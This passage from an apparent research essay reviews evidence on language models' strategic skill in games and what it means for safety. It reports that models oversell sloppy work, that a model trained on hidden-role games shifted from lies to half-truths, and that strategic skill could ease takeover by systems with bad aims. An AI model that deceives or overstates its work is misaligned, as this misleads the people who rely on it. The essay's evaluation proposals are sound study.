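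ACPBench consists of questions about plans and has no opponents, so it covers only part of strategy. GTBench, a 2024 collection of ten games, provides an early hint about games against opponents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports its finding that pretraining on code greatly helped models' strategic reasoning. The same overview describes a 2024 test of social intelligence. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, mainly because of its logical and mathematical reasoning, but all the models were at least 11% behind people.

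GENSTRAT shows how far general models have come since then. It tested 12 models, none of which is known to be a game specialist. For the main tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games from their generator, so the models could know general principles of betting but couldn't have memorized the solutions. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 3.3 chips per game ahead of last-placed Llama 3.3 70B, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

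The researchers could solve 27 of the games exactly, which means finding a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Five leading models broke even against these strategies, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. By this standard, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions lost no chips on average. Breaking even against a perfect opponent doesn't require perfect play, because in many positions two moves do equally well. But Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent who exploited the top models' habits could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal.

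The models differed most in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The gap between the best and worst model was 1.8 chips in the third of the games where this mattered least, and 5.0 in the third where it mattered most. That looks like a difference in planning, although the games were short, because the generator rejected any in which random players needed more than ten moves each on average.

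Skill also seemed to be general across games. Models' strength on the 50 betting games predicted their ranking on six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.90 after controlling for the models' standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. This is encouraging for the third step of the argument, but only ten models took part, and the interval around the 0.90 runs from 0.34 to 1.00. People's preferences are also a poor measure of reasoning, so the same result could appear if good reasoners were simply good at every game.

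Strategic skill doesn't appear to rise with every release. Claude Fable 5.1, tested in September, got the same rating as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Shadarevian and colleagues had tested in the spring, though Fable's rating is less certain because it played fewer opponents.

The models were weakest at adapting to a particular opponent. The researchers had them play against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's strategy written out in the rules. On a scale where 1 is the best possible response, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the strategy and 0.81 when it couldn't (scores slightly above 1 are due to chance). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. In ordinary matches, writing more about the opponent wasn't associated with better results, partly because each match was a single deal, which gave the models very little information about the opponent.

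Language models can play cards almost perfectly but perform much worse in less structured settings. In early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR studied the strongest internal models at four companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement or modelling adversaries. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in everyday use, where models oversell sloppy work mainly on large tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check.

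The scarce-feedback view predicts this pattern. The pattern also counts against the fourth step, because if skill at short games carried over easily, models this good at them should have had better strategic judgement. But the comparison is loose, because METR's findings predate GPT-6 Astra and strategic judgement in a months-long engineering project requires much knowledge that no card game tests.

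ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) reports another failure, in which all the major models lost money on KellyBench, a sports-betting test. Sports results are quick and certain, so unclear feedback can't fully explain the losses. Bookmakers set the odds in their own favour, so most people who bet on sports lose money too, and the result is weak evidence about how models compare with human strategists.

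### What developers have said about training on games

GENSTRAT can't show which route produced the models' skill, because developers don't publish full accounts of their training. Google DeepMind has said the most about games. In August 2026, it called games "the engine of AI research" and traced its own history from Atari through AlphaGo (Google DeepMind, 2026). The most specific public information is about SIMA 2, the company's video-game agent.

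Google presents games mainly as tests for its general models. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a public platform for chess, poker and Werewolf as a way to measure planning and adaptation. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all of the platform's rankings in early 2026. Neither source specifies whether Gemini practised such games in training. ByteDance has been more explicit about training Game-TARS on games, but Game-TARS is a specialised agent rather than a general model.

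### Consequences for safety

If models can gain strategic skill from games, mathematics or code, restricting training on real-world strategy might not stop them from acquiring it. A regulator could ask developers to leave military plans, political campaigns and records of business negotiations out of the training data. This would limit what models learn about how armies and companies work, which might be useful. But they could still learn to plan around an opponent from betting games, or to work through long chains of consequences from code. A rule broad enough to cover those sources would remove much of the training that makes models useful. It would also be hard to enforce, since a word game like Taboo doesn't look like strategy training.

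If the fourth step fails, such restrictions would work better. Developers would need records of long, real-world projects and their outcomes, and progress would depend on who had them. Regulators could watch for efforts to collect these records. They would still have to consider ordinary use, because an assistant that follows up on its own advice collects feedback on strategy even if no one calls it training.

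Nobody knows yet which of these is closer to the truth, so evaluators need tests that would detect indirect gains early. They could start with newly generated games, especially those in which the best move depends on later events. A harder test would be repeated play against the same opponent, whose strategy is hidden. GPT-5.4's scores of 0.81 without the opponent's strategy and 1.02 with it provide reference points. A model that began near 0.81 and approached 1 over twenty deals would be working out the opponent's strategy, which GENSTRAT didn't test. Evaluators could also run negotiations like the one over the water plant in pairs. They would change the law or replace a mayor halfway through only one negotiation in each pair, then compare how well the model does in the two.

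Running these tests on the same model before and after each training stage would help show where a gain came from. If scores in the changing negotiation rose after a stage of only mathematics and card games, that would be direct evidence that a model can acquire strategic competence without training on negotiation itself.

Waiting for obvious improvements in real work could be a mistake. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that ability on tasks that are hard to verify may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly, so evaluators should track partial progress. Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. If a model already has good information about other players but doesn't act on it, a fairly small amount of training could change its behaviour a lot. Asking the model what it believes would underestimate what it knows, while a short test could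 overestimate its ability by missing mistakes that appear only later.

Honesty needs to be tested separately. After training on hidden-role games, He and colleagues' model moved from outright lies towards half-truths in sales conversations. An evaluation that measured only whether the model got a better deal would have missed this shift or counted it as an improvement. The researchers recommend monitoring deception both inside and outside the games.

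*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a threshold for serious concern: an agent better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Good results in betting games are far from that threshold, but they could be an early sign of movement towards it if the fourth step is right.

More strategic competence could help or harm safety. The essay from February 2026 proposes deliberately increasing it in AI systems, in the hope that they would recognise that improving themselves rapidly is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. It also warns that the same skill would make it easier for systems with bad aims to take over. Games could be a way to carry out the proposal with few resources, but rewarding systems for winning does nothing to ensure that their aims are good.
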